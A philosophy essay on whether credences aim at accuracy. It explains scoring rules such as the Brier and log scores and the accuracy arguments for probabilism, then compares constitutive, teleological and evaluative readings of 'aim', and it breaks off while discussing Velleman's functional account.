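# Do credences aim at accuracy? Constitutive, teleological and evaluative readings

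## Credences, accuracy scores and what "aim" might mean

Accuracy-first epistemology is a programme in the theory of knowledge that treats closeness to the truth as the fundamental good a state of opinion can have, and derives the rules of rational opinion from it. It concerns degrees of belief rather than plain beliefs. Someone who thinks rain fairly likely has some confidence that it will rain, but doesn't simply believe or disbelieve it. Philosophers call this confidence her credence and represent it by a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Her credence function assigns such a number to every proposition on which she has an opinion.

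Philosophers in the programme often express its guiding idea by saying that credences aim at accuracy, much as older writers said that belief aims at truth. They have proved many theorems about accuracy but have reached much less agreement on what "aim" means. The disagreement matters because a theorem about accuracy bears on how a person ought to think only if accuracy has some authority over her thinking.

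### Measuring distance from the truth

A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. This settles only the easy comparisons. Comparing whole credence functions requires an inaccuracy measure, also called a scoring rule, which penalizes a credence according to whether the proposition is true or false.

The best-known measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. Write w(X) for the truth value of proposition X in a possible world w: 1 if X is true there, 0 if it is false. The penalty for a credence function c in that world is then

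B(c, w) = Σ (w(X) − c(X))²

where the sum runs over all the propositions on which the person has an opinion. (Some authors average instead of summing. For a fixed set of propositions this changes no ranking.)

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what turned out true. For a single proposition X it is

−ln c(X) if X is true, and −ln(1 − c(X)) if X is false.

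The two measures penalise confident mistakes very differently. A credence of 0.99 in a falsehood receives a penalty of about 0.98 on the Brier score, where the maximum for one proposition is 1, and about 4.6 on the log score, where complete certainty in a falsehood receives an infinite penalty. The log score averaged over a body of training text is the cross-entropy loss that developers of language models minimise.

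Under both measures, a person expects a lower penalty for her own credence than for any other, and most of the theorems need this property. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.7. For any credence x, she expects a Brier penalty of (1 − x)² with probability 0.7, if it rains, and x² with probability 0.3, if it stays dry. Her expected penalty is therefore 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for her own credence and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 for a credence of 0.9. The general formula is 0.21 + (x − 0.7)², which increases as x moves away from 0.7 in either direction.

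The same is true whatever probability she starts from. A measure is strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms expects those credences, and no others, to have the lowest penalty. Not every sensible-looking measure qualifies. The plain distance between credence and truth value, without the square, does not:

| Credence in rain | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty | Expected plain distance |
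|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

All the figures are expected values calculated from a credence of 0.7. Anyone who thought rain was 70 per cent likely and wanted to minimise expected plain distance would become certain that it will rain.

### From accuracy to the probability axioms

Probabilism is the norm that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is below 0, a logical truth gets credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Credences in rain and in no rain should therefore add up to 1, so a person with credence 0.6 in both breaks the norm.

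The traditional complaint against her, the Dutch book argument, is that betting in line with her credences will lose her money. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, so she will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, thought this was the wrong kind of reason to fault her credences. Being disposed to lose money is a practical failing, and someone could grant it and still ask what is wrong with the credences as a picture of the world.

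His alternative was to score them for accuracy. If it rains, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a Brier penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it stays dry, the penalty is 0.6² + 0.4², which is also 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. They would therefore be more accurate whether or not it rains, and she can work this out without checking the weather, provided her credences do not affect it. When one credence function has a lower penalty than another in every possible world, the first dominates the second.

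The argument also works for asymmetric examples. Joyce considers credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation, which add up to less than 1. The Brier penalties for the two credences sum to 0.20 if the proposition is true and 1.00 if it is false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 reduce these totals to 0.18 and 0.98. A graph shows why such an improvement is available whenever credences violate the axioms. If one axis is the credence in rain and the other is the credence in no rain, the two possible states of the world are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the credences that obey the axioms lie on the straight line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to whichever corner is actual. A perpendicular from any point off the line meets the line at a point nearer to both corners.

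The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states the general result for every measure that is continuous and strictly proper. Each credence function that violates the axioms is dominated by some probability function, and nothing dominates a probability function, even in the weak sense of being at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in some. Without the second part, the first would prove little, because if every credence function were dominated, that could hardly count against the ones that violate the axioms in particular.

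Joyce's own 1998 theorem covers the first half, and he derived it from six conditions on inaccuracy measures rather than from strict propriety. Most of them are mild. Inaccuracy must vary continuously with the credences and depend only on the credences and the truth values, and moving one credence nearer to the truth while leaving the rest alone must reduce it. Weak Convexity is more demanding. It requires that if two different credence functions are equally inaccurate, the one halfway between them is less inaccurate than either. Joyce reasons that if a change of opinion brings no gain in accuracy, a second change of the same size in the same direction should not leave accuracy at its original level.

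Plain distance fails this condition. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total distance from the truth of 1 in either kind of weather, as do credences of 0.5 and 0.5 and every pair between them. No pair of credences beats 0.6 and 0.6 in both kinds of weather on this measure, so the argument doesn't rule them out. Whether accuracy supports probabilism therefore depends on what counts as accuracy.

Joyce's later work offers a further defence of strict propriety, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that for any probability function, some possible body of evidence makes it the only rational response. If the measure were not strictly proper, a person with some such function would expect another to be at least as accurate. She could then rationally switch to it with no change in her evidence, so her original function would not be the only rational response. For example, someone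 who knows that a coin lands heads with a chance of 0.7, and knows nothing else relevant, should surely have credence 0.7 in heads. But if inaccuracy were plain distance from the truth, she would expect credence 1 to be more accurate. Alan Hájek has criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew has defended it. I think a sceptic could also object that it relies on a prior judgement about which credences the evidence supports, although the programme was supposed to begin with accuracy.

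Accuracy-firsters use expected accuracy, rather than dominance, to support conditionalization, the standard rule for updating credences. Under this rule, a person who learns E sets her new credence in X to her old credence in X-and-E divided by her old credence in E. Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalisation* that, under certain conditions, chiefly strict propriety, only this rule maximizes the expected accuracy of her new credences, as calculated with her old ones.

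These theorems alone don't show that it is irrational to have a credence function when another is more accurate in every world. To reach that conclusion, a philosopher has to add a norm, usually borrowed from the theory of rational choice, that it is irrational to take an option if some undominated option is better in every world. The norm hardly needs defending for a person choosing between investments, because she wants the money. But people do not usually choose their credences, and many people have never thought about how accurate theirs are. The claim that credences aim at accuracy is meant to explain why the norm applies to them anyway.

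### What the founding authors wrote

Joyce describes the epistemically rational person as a kind of "accuracy miser", who seeks accuracy as an ordinary miser seeks wealth. He writes that a rational believer "must aim" to hold accurate credences, where accuracy is a matter of degree. To show how credences differ from plain beliefs, he compares guessing with estimating how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten turns at bat. If the player gets three, a guess of two is simply wrong, but an estimate of two is close. On this view, credences are like estimates of truth values.

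His official principle, the Norm of Gradational Accuracy, combines two demands. A rational person must evaluate her credences by their accuracy, and she must also strive to hold a system of credences that, in her best judgement, is likely to be at least as accurate as any alternative. These demands are quite different, because someone can judge a thing by a standard without trying to produce anything that meets it, as when she judges a portrait by its likeness to the sitter.

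Joyce knew that the basis of such a norm was open. In a footnote on the corresponding norm for plain belief, he lists three accounts of its force. It might be an intellectual obligation on all believers, as Roderick Chisholm held. It might be partly constitutive of being a believer, so that an attitude does not count as a belief unless its holder is committed to regarding it as successful only if it is true; he cites Elizabeth Anscombe, Michael Smith and David Velleman for this view. Or it might come from our practices of epistemic evaluation, as Richard Foley proposed. Joyce adds that the options for credences are roughly the same and that the choice "does not matter" for his purposes. That is reasonable for a proof about the norm's consequences, but it means that the paper from which much of this literature developed deliberately leaves the sense of "aim" undecided.

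Later writers chose different words, and Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* collects several of their formulations. For Greaves and Wallace, to be epistemically rational is to take steps that one can "reasonably" expect to "bring about epistemically good outcomes". This treats rationality as a matter of acting to produce a good result. Allan Gibbard is more guarded. In the passage that Carr quotes, a person who forms her credences rationally does so "as if she were voluntarily choosing her credences with the pure aim of truth". Strictly, this attributes no aim to anyone and only describes a pattern that rational credences fit, which could have many explanations.

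Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, speak of duty instead: an agent "ought to approximate the truth", meaning that she ought to minimise her inaccuracy. They then replace this with more exact norms that demand something quite different. Under the norm for a single moment, a person ought to have the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated using her own current credences. Someone whose evidence leaves open whether it will rain might have credence 0.01 in rain and 0.99 in no rain. If it rains, she has approximated the truth about as badly as anyone could, with a Brier penalty of 1.96 out of a possible 2. Yet she meets the exact norm, since the quadratic measures that Leitgeb and Pettigrew endorse are strictly proper and her credences obey the probability axioms. The norm requires her credences to fit her own estimate of their accuracy,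 which they can do without being close to the truth.

Later statements of the programme tend to use the language of means and ends. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, introduce it as the view that epistemic norms bind because they are "good means toward the end of securing accuracy", though they also distinguish the value of being in a credal state from the value of the act of adopting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* sums up the wider family of views in the slogan that the epistemic good is prior to the epistemic right, meaning that an account of what makes opinions good comes first and determines which opinions a person should have.

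Carr argues that the quotations do not match the mathematics. Taken at face value, the quotations describe a person who forms credences in order to be accurate. But the formal rules compare credence functions at every possible world, including worlds where nobody has the credences in question, and it is hard to see how a person could be pursuing accuracy in a world where she does not hold the opinion being assessed. Carr concludes that the rules need some other justification, and that until they have one they cannot justify probabilism or conditionalization. This may be too severe on Gibbard, whose "as if" leaves him room to reply. The objection is stronger against the others, because they present the aim as the reason for obeying the rules. Brett Topey makes a related point about conditionalization alone. He accepts that Greaves and Wallace's proof is valid, but holds that it is a further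 question what philosophical conclusions one may draw from it.

### Two questions and three readings

The claim that credences aim at accuracy raises the questions of what they aim at and in what sense they aim at it.

Accuracy has had rivals as the aim of credence. Bas van Fraassen proposed calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Of the propositions to which a person gives credence 0.8, for example, about four in five should be true. Joyce objected that a person can be well calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose that two of four propositions are true. Credence 0.5 in all four is perfectly calibrated. Credences of 1 in both truths and of 0.1 and 0 in the falsehoods are slightly miscalibrated, although each is closer to the truth. One might also propose that credences should match objective chances, fit the evidence, or combine accuracy with other virtues, such as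 simplicity and informativeness. In 1998 Joyce counted accuracy as one virtue among several. The claim that it is the fundamental one came from the programme that grew out of his paper.

Even if we settled what credences aim at, we would still need to say what "aim" means. An archer, a thermostat and a flower-show judge all have some standard of success, but only the archer is trying to hit a target. Three readings of "aim" are worth distinguishing for credences: constitutive, teleological and evaluative.

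On the constitutive reading, being subject to a norm of accuracy is part of what makes a state a credence. This might explain why the norm applies even to a person who says she does not care about accuracy, since a state not subject to it would not be a credence. Defenders of this reading have to explain how a state can violate the norm and still be a credence, as a wishful thinker's confidence presumably does. They also have to explain why the norm that separates credence from supposing or imagining should be strict enough to yield the probability axioms. A rough requirement to be more confident in truths than in falsehoods would seem to separate them just as well, and measuring inaccuracy by plain distance from the truth satisfies that requirement.

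On the teleological reading, accuracy is an end or function that credences serve, or that the person or system forming them serves. This makes borrowing from the theory of rational choice seem natural, because that theory is about the pursuit of ends. But it raises the question of whose end accuracy is and how it became one, since people mostly find themselves with their credences rather than choosing them. Ends also permit trade-offs, as when an investor accepts a small loss on one holding for a large gain on the others. Someone who regards accuracy as an end must either accept that a little accuracy in one credence can be traded for a lot in others or explain why it can't.

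On the evaluative reading, accuracy ranks credences as better or worse without implying a purpose or duty to promote it. This suits the fact that credences are largely involuntary, since nobody has to be trying to do anything. Carr notes that one can treat the formal project as third-person assessment rather than guidance. It is harder to explain when a low ranking makes credences irrational. If it rains, credence 0.5 in rain ranks below credence 1, but no one calls it irrational for that reason. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain rank below 0.5 in each whether or not it rains. A defender of the evaluative reading has to explain, without appealing to the person's aims, why ranking lower in every possible world is irrational when ranking lower in the actual world is not.

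## Accuracy as a norm that makes a state a credence

The constitutive reading began as an account of plain belief. Bernard Williams wrote in the early 1970s that beliefs aim at truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, he meant that we assess beliefs as true or false, that to believe something is to believe it true, and that someone who says "I believe it's raining" is normally claiming, with some caution, that it is raining. He used the idea to argue that nobody can believe at will. *Truth and the Aim of Belief* (Engel 2005) explains that, for Williams, a person who knew she could acquire a belief whether or not it was true could hardly regard the result as a belief, because a belief purports to represent reality.

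Later writers took the phrase to name a single feature that makes a state a belief. Many, including Ralph Wedgwood and Nishi Shah, identified this feature with the norm that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true.

### Belief and the rules of chess

Wedgwood compares the norm to the rules of a game. Part of what makes something a chess move is that the rules of chess apply to it, so players can call it legal or illegal. Similarly, a state counts as a belief only if it can be assessed as correct when true and incorrect when false.

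The comparison works only up to a point. Wilkinson (2014), discussing whether delusions are beliefs, distinguishes a bad chess move, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, from moving a bishop like a rook, which isn't a chess move at all. If the truth norm worked like the rule for bishops, a false belief would not be a belief, and people obviously have false beliefs. Normativists therefore hold only that every belief is subject to the norm, not that every belief satisfies it. Citizenship is a better comparison, because being a citizen consists partly in having certain duties, and a citizen who neglects them is still a citizen. Similarly, the wishful thinker's confidence is a credence because the norm applies to it, and it is defective because it breaks the norm.

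Wedgwood holds that the norm belongs to the nature of belief, and Shah holds that it belongs to the concept. A thing's nature can include something that its concept does not. Water is by nature H₂O, but people understood the concept of water long before they knew any chemistry. Schnurr (2017) calls the first view state normativism and the second conceptual normativism, and argues against both in the thesis *The Unruly Mind*.

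Shah's argument for the conceptual view starts from deliberation. Someone deciding whether to believe that it is raining asks whether it is raining, and ignores whether the belief would cheer her up. Shah's explanation is that anyone who applies the concept of belief understands that she should believe something only if it is true. When she isn't deliberating, she need not apply the concept, so wishful thinking can influence what she believes. Critics reply that people often accept a norm without being motivated by it, so grasping the concept wouldn't guarantee that she considers only the evidence.

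Wedgwood argues that true beliefs are necessarily correct and false ones necessarily incorrect, and infers that this norm is part of what belief is. His critics reply, using an example from Kit Fine, that a necessary property need not be part of a thing's nature. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set containing only Socrates, but belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates. The same objection applies to credences. Every credence necessarily has a Brier score, but so does any number written next to a proposition. Having a score therefore doesn't show that a norm of accuracy makes a state a credence.

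Wedgwood's kind of view matters more for credences than Shah's. Hájek and Lin (2017) point out in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?* that small children are familiar with the idea of belief, whereas "credence" is a semi-technical term that Bayesians coined. A norm contained in the concept of credence could explain how philosophers classify states of mind, but it could hardly explain why a child who has never encountered the concept ought to have accurate credences.

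### Credences, suppositions and guesses

Many normativists claim that the norm of truth is what distinguishes belief from supposing, imagining and guessing. This is stronger than claiming that the norm applies to every belief, since a norm could apply to every belief and to other states too.

There is a good case for extending the idea to credence. A lawyer who supposes for the sake of argument that her client is guilty makes no mistake if he is innocent. An actor playing a man who is nearly certain of winning at cards isn't overconfident. But a juror with credence 0.95 in the defendant's guilt has got something wrong if he is innocent, however good the evidence was. She is also less accurate than a juror with credence 0.6, with a Brier penalty of 0.90 rather than 0.36. The lawyer could suppose that guilt is 95 per cent likely, just as the juror thinks, and still make no mistake. A norm that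 applies to the juror's state but not the lawyer's would explain the difference.

Guesses are harder to separate from credences. Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, observes that a guesser intends to guess truly and that a false guess fails as a guess. So a standard of truth applies to guesses as well as to beliefs. Raleigh, who defends a constitutive truth norm for belief, treats guessing similarly in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*.

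Guesses and credences still differ in what a person can do without fault. Asked to call a fair coin, she can say "heads" even though she thinks tails is just as likely. If the coin lands tails, her guess was wrong, but she was not at fault for making it. If she had instead become 90 per cent confident of heads, she would have been at fault even before the coin landed. Calculated from even odds, the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 in heads and 0.41 for a credence of 0.9, whereas a guess of heads is as likely to be right as a guess of tails.

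For a person with credence 0.5, every credence has the same expected distance from the truth, 0.5, so plain distance does not distinguish between them. For anyone who leans either way, plain distance favours certainty, so a norm based on it would make her credences as extreme as guesses. This gives the constitutive reading a partial answer to why the norm should be more exact than "be more confident in truths than in falsehoods". The answer is partial because some measures that are not strictly proper also distinguish credences from guesses. If the penalty were the cube of the distance, for example, a person with credence 0.7 would expect a credence of about 0.60 to do best, which is neither a guess nor her own credence.

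### The fair coin

The obvious norm for credences is modeled on the one for belief. Joyce notes that traditional epistemology takes its standard from William James's two commandments, to believe the truth and to avoid error. Applied to credences, these require credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.

Someone who knows only that a coin is fair should have credence 0.5 in heads. But the coin will land heads or it won't, so the norm requires either 1 or 0, and 0.5 breaks it in both cases. Someone with a false but well-supported belief breaks the norm of truth without knowing it. The person with the coin knows for certain that she is breaking the accuracy norm and that it would be irrational to change her credence to 1 or 0.

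Engel rejects the rule that one ought to believe every truth, since nobody need have a belief about the exact number of blades of grass in a garden. His rule for plain belief is that one ought to believe a proposition only if it is true, so a person who suspends judgement about the coin fully complies with it. Credence offers no equivalent option, because even a credence of 0.5, which might look like suspended judgement, receives a penalty of 0.25.

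Littlejohn, in *The Right in the Good*, sees a threat of scepticism here. If all we know about non-extreme credences is that they fall short of the ideal, a person might do better to have no credences at all, if she could. On the Brier score, someone with no credences has a total penalty of 0, the same as an omniscient person, while anyone with a rational credence about a fair coin has a higher penalty.

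One could reply that having an opinion is valuable in itself. Suppose we score each credence by subtracting its penalty from a fixed bonus. With a bonus of 0.25, credence 0.5 in heads scores the same as having no opinion, and with a larger bonus it scores higher. But adding the same bonus to every credence in a proposition never changes which one has the best expected score, so strict propriety doesn't determine how large the bonus should be. Littlejohn complains that accuracy-firsters owe an argument that settles whether to have credences at all, and their measures were built to compare credences in a fixed set of propositions.

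### Correctness by degrees

The most natural reply to the coin case is that credences are not simply correct or incorrect. This reply rests on Hájek and Lin's point that an intermediate credence can be more or less accurate but cannot be true. On this view, a credence of 0.5 in heads is neither a success nor a failure. If the coin lands heads, it is more accurate than a credence of 0.2 and less accurate than one of 0.8.

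*Guesswork* (Horowitz 2026) offers an account of the accuracy of credences that doesn't use numerical penalties. On her account, credences gain accuracy by licensing true guesses and lose it by licensing false ones. A person forced to choose between two propositions may guess the one she has more credence in, or either if she has the same credence in both. Only choices between a truth and a falsehood count. Credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails licenses one true guess and one false one, and Horowitz ranks it between credences that license only the true guess and credences that license only the false one.

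The account also explains why higher credence in a truth is better. Suppose a coin lands heads and a fair die lands on six. Before the throws, a sensible person has credence 0.5 in heads and about 0.83 that the die will not show a six. If asked to choose between these two propositions, she must guess that the die will not show a six, which is false. Someone with credence 0.9 in heads and the same opinion about the die would guess heads, which is true. The account therefore keeps the awkward result that, when the coin lands heads, a lucky 0.9 is more accurate than a sensible 0.5, and 1 is more accurate still.

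Each way of turning a scale of this kind into a norm creates a problem for the constitutive reading. If a person must be as accurate as possible, the same problem arises as in the coin case. Suppose instead that she only has to be accurate enough. If she has credence 0.1 in rain on excellent evidence, it will still sometimes rain, and her penalty will then be 0.81. A threshold lenient enough to pass her in those cases would also pass every higher credence, whatever the evidence.

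The requirement might instead be Leitgeb and Pettigrew's, to have whatever credence one expects to be most accurate. Credence 0.5 in heads now meets the requirement, but under a strictly proper measure so does 0.9, because a person with either credence expects her own to be most accurate. The requirement therefore does not fault a person who is 90 per cent confident that a coin she knows to be fair will land heads. To fault her, one has to add that her credences should fit her evidence, and this added requirement then rules out her credence, which the accuracy requirement was supposed to do.

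Someone deliberating about how confident to be that it will rain settles the matter by asking how likely rain is given what she knows, not by finding out whether it will rain. Shah's argument, applied to credences, therefore supports a norm of fitting the evidence at least as well as it supports a norm of being close to the truth.

### Chance and knowledge as rival targets

Alan Hájek has proposed that a credence is vindicated by objective chance, the probability an event has in the world itself, rather than by truth. A credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads would then be exactly right. Pettigrew's *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle* builds an argument on this idea by replacing truth values with chances in Joyce's proof. The Principal Principle is the rule that credences should match known chances.

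*Chance, Credence and Circles* (Cariani 2016) illustrates the appeal of taking chance, rather than truth, as the target of credence. Diana, a basketball player, is about to attempt a three-point shot. Steph is certain that her chance of scoring is 0.4 but has credence 0.9 that she will score. Something is plainly wrong with him. But his credences can still obey the probability axioms, and if they do, no other credences dominate them when truth is the target. When chance is the target, his credence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.25, while a credence of 0.4 would receive none.

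Pettigrew himself later rejected the proposal as a departure from accuracy. In his view the chances are "information-losing summaries of the truths", and it is hard to see why someone who cares about accuracy should want to match a summary rather than the truths themselves.

A simpler objection is that, on the usual view, chances change with time. Once the coin has landed, the chance of heads is 1 or 0. If the coin is hidden under a cup, a credence of 0.5 in heads is as rational as before, but it is now as far from the chance as from the truth. Hájek and Lin describe a similar case in passing. A person might have credence 0.7 that the chance of rain is 1 and credence 0.3 that it is 0. Her credence in rain should then be 0.7, though she is certain that the chance is not 0.7. Like the person with the coin, she knows that her credence misses its target, and she is right not to change it. The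 proposal helps only where people know the chances, or at least have no reason to think their credences differ from them.

Other philosophers would replace truth with knowledge. Engel and Timothy Williamson do so for plain belief, and Williamson describes believing something without knowing it as a kind of "botched knowing". In one of his examples, a zoo visitor believes that the animal in front of him is a zebra, unaware that most of the other animals are farm animals in disguise. His belief is true and reasonable, but Williamson thinks he still needs an excuse for it. Critics reply that if anything is wrong, it is the visitor's background belief about the rest of the zoo.

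Littlejohn extends the knowledge view to credences and argues that they lack what makes good beliefs good. He thinks belief is good when it puts us in touch with facts, so that those facts can be our reasons for feeling or doing things. He holds that only knowledge does this, and that a credence short of full belief cannot. In an example he borrows from Jonathan Adler, a student suspects that her teacher lowered her grade because she refused his advances. She does not feel a mild resentment in proportion to her confidence, and she can't resent him for lowering the grade until she believes that he did it for that reason. If Littlejohn is right, a credence's accuracy does not make up for what it lacks.

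The argument shows that credences don't do what full beliefs do, but it is less clear that they do nothing of value. A person with credence 0.4 in rain takes an umbrella that she would have left at home at 0.01. Littlejohn could say that her reason is a full belief that rain is fairly likely. But people adjust their behaviour to much finer differences in confidence than they could put into such a belief. A standard for how well credences guide behaviour need not be the standard for full belief.

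Knowledge can also play a less direct role. Leitgeb and Pettigrew assess a person's credences only at the worlds that her knowledge does not rule out. Someone who doesn't know how the coin landed must consider both outcomes, and no other credence dominates her 0.5 in heads. If she knows that it landed heads, she has to consider only worlds where it did, and a credence of 1 is more accurate than 0.5 in all of them. Truth is still the target, and knowledge only limits the possibilities. Siscoe (2022), in *Credal accuracy and knowledge*, objects that this makes the norms for credences depend on the norms for belief. That is awkward for the many accuracy-firsters who think the norms for credences are more basic. Those who are content to let credence depend on belief can accept this result, but they can no longer explain what a credence is by accuracy alone.

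### Carr's argument against the ideal

A defender can instead keep the norm of credence 1 in truths and 0 in falsehoods but deny that it is meant to guide anyone. On this view, the norm describes an ideal, and rationality consists in doing one's best without knowing where the ideal lies. Practical decisions have the same structure. In Frank Jackson's well-known example, a doctor has two drugs, one of which would cure her patient and the other kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. She should prescribe a third drug that only relieves the symptoms, although she knows it is not the best one for him. The fair coin alone is no objection to the norm of truth unless the doctor's case is also an objection to the norm of doing what is best for the patient.

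This seems the best of the replies, but it needs an ideal that someone could at least describe. Carr argues in *Should You Believe the Truth?* that no description of it is acceptable. She takes "you ought to believe it" to mean that you believe it in every ideal world, and asks which worlds are ideal.

Suppose first that in an ideal world you believe exactly the truths about the actual world. There is some truth you don't actually believe, perhaps that the number of stars is even. It is then also true that you don't believe the number of stars is even. So you ought to believe both propositions, but believing the first would make the second false. In terms of credence, you ought to be certain of something and also certain that you are not certain of it.

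Suppose instead that an ideal world is any world in which you believe all and only the truths about that world. These worlds can differ in any way compatible with your omniscience, so some contain no cats, and in those you don't believe that there are cats. It is therefore not the case that you ought to believe that there are cats.

Carr argues that you can't be made omniscient by changing only what you believe and holding all other facts fixed. Carr's example is the sentence "You're omniscient or Hillary Clinton is the US president." This sentence is false, so it would have to stay false, but your omniscience would make it true.

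The most promising ideal is the nearest world in which you are omniscient. In that world you know how to cure cancer. If you keep the cure to yourself, you correctly believe there that you are letting people die needlessly. If you share it, you correctly believe that you will share it. If your omniscience lasts only a moment, you correctly believe that you are about to lose almost everything you know. In each version, the norm requires you now to believe something false about yourself, and its falsehood is not an intellectual failing of yours. Carr concludes that propositions about a person's beliefs can't be cleanly separated from other propositions, so excluding beliefs about beliefs can't rescue the norm.

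Requiring the greatest possible accuracy instead of omniscience does not solve the problem. Suppose a proposition is true and nobody has a credence above 0.5 in it. The most accurate credences compatible with both facts are 0.5 in the proposition, 0 in its negation and 1 in the claim about everyone's credences, for a total Brier penalty of 0.25. Raising the credence in the negation to 0.5 would satisfy the probability axioms but double the penalty. The norm would therefore require incoherence, and in ordinary circumstances, since the same situation arises whenever a fair coin is tossed and lands heads. If we hold fixed every fact about a person's credences, the only credences compatible with the facts are the ones she has, so she cannot fail to comply. Holding fixed only some of these facts avoids this result, but Carr finds any choice of which ones arbitrary.

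Raleigh's norm is weaker because it forbids false beliefs but never requires true ones. Carr replies that a person can satisfy it by suspending judgement about everything, while any belief risks breaking it, so the safe course is to be a sceptic. Littlejohn raises a very similar problem about credences.

A defender of the constitutive reading could retreat to a norm that applies to each proposition separately. You ought to be certain that the number of stars is even, and you ought to be certain that you are not certain of it, but you are not required to be both at once. This norm survives Carr's argument, but Carr objects that it does not apply to whole states of opinion. That may not matter much for explaining what makes a single state a credence, but it prevents the reading from using the theorems to support probabilism. Suppose someone has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. Considered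 separately, neither is dominated, since each is more accurate than 0.5 in one kind of weather and less accurate in the other. They are certain to do worse than 0.5 and 0.5 only when their penalties are added together.

### Critics who deny that any norm is constitutive

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the whole approach. Their best-known argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that a norm of truth cannot guide anyone. To follow the rule "believe only what is true", a person must first form an opinion about whether the proposition is true. Once she thinks it is true, she already believes it, and the rule only requires her to keep believing it. Paul Boghossian and Wedgwood answer that the norm guides indirectly, by explaining why we should follow rules of evidence that we can apply. Shah and Velleman answer that it guides people when they deliberate, by directing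 their attention to the evidence.

The argument applies to coherent credences, which are those that obey the probability axioms. Under a strictly proper measure, telling someone with coherent credences to be accurate gives her no reason to change them. But someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can work out that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate without first forming an opinion about the weather. So the accuracy norm gives her some guidance, whereas the rule about belief would give none. It stops guiding her once her credences are coherent, even if they are still unreasonable.

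Glüer and Wikforss also doubt that we need a norm to say what belief is. Believing something might just be holding it true, or being in a state with a certain role in producing behaviour. Normativists object that pretending and accepting for the sake of argument have similar effects on behaviour. This objection looks weaker for credences. A person with credence 0.7 in rain will, other things being equal, pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. An actor playing her will not spend his own money this way. If such dispositions are enough to distinguish credences from pretences, the constitutive reading loses its main support, the claim that only a norm could do so.

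The remaining objection is that norms seem to apply only to what people can choose to do or not do, and most beliefs form automatically. Matthew Chrisman has replied that some norms specify how things ought to be without requiring anyone to do anything. A clock ought to show the right time, for example, though it can't choose to. Such norms don't require control, so the reply suits credences, which people seldom choose. But a clock ought to be right because people make clocks to tell the time. If credences ought to be accurate in the same way, their purpose or function explains the norm.

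## Accuracy as an end that credences serve

A defender of the teleological reading (from *telos*, the Greek word for an end) has to say where the purpose of credences comes from, since nobody designed them. It might come from the person, who intends her credences to be accurate, or from the cognitive system that produces them, which could have that function whatever she intends. Or accuracy might be good, and credences rational because they promote it. An objection that refutes one of these views may not apply to the others.

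### The intention to get it right

In *Transparency, Doxastic Norms, and the Aim of Belief*, Steglich-Petersen (2013) continues a defence of the teleological view that he began in 2006. On his earlier account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, believing something is accepting it with the purpose of getting its truth value right. Similarly, putting a key under a doormat counts as hiding it only if the person means others not to find it.

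Owens rejects the view but first makes a good case for it. He compares the believer to a stamp collector who wants only Penny Blacks. She should examine a stamp before buying it because doing so is a means to getting what she wants. Attending to evidence is likewise a means for a believer who wants truth. Suppose someone offers the believer a fortune to believe something against her evidence. On this view, she doesn't count as forming a belief unless she is trying to believe only what is true, and the fortune has no bearing on whether she will succeed.

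A standard of correctness alone would not explain this. Owens points out that false assertions are incorrect, yet a liar makes genuine assertions that she intends to be false. It can be quite reasonable for her to ignore the evidence, because she does not aim to meet the standard.

The intention version suits some credences well. A weather forecaster whose employer grades her by the Brier score intends the number she chooses each morning to be close to the truth. But most credences don't begin that way. A person wakes up, hears dripping and is fairly confident that it's raining, without having set out to estimate anything. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, object that belief cannot require a literal aim, because perception produces many beliefs without any goal on the believer's part. Vermaire (2024) describes a popular proposal about inference, on which a woman who infers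 from her existing beliefs that she can't buy gin today is pursuing the truth in doing so. This proposal is easier to accept, but it doesn't cover the credence of the person who hears dripping.

Steglich-Petersen answers that deliberate beliefs are the primary kind, and that other states count as beliefs because they do, to some degree, what someone deliberately forming a belief would want. By the same reasoning, the sleeper's confidence is a credence because it roughly achieves what the forecaster is trying to achieve. That may be enough to classify it, but it doesn't explain why the sleeper should respect the evidence, because she has no aim that respecting it would serve.

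### A function below the level of intention

David Velleman's account in "The Aim of Belief" (2000) allows a sleeping person's beliefs to have an aim. Velleman held that belief differs from supposing and imagining in the aim with which a person represents something as true. Sometimes the person intends that aim herself. More often, part of her cognitive system has the function of keeping what she accepts in line with the truth, and does so more or less automatically.

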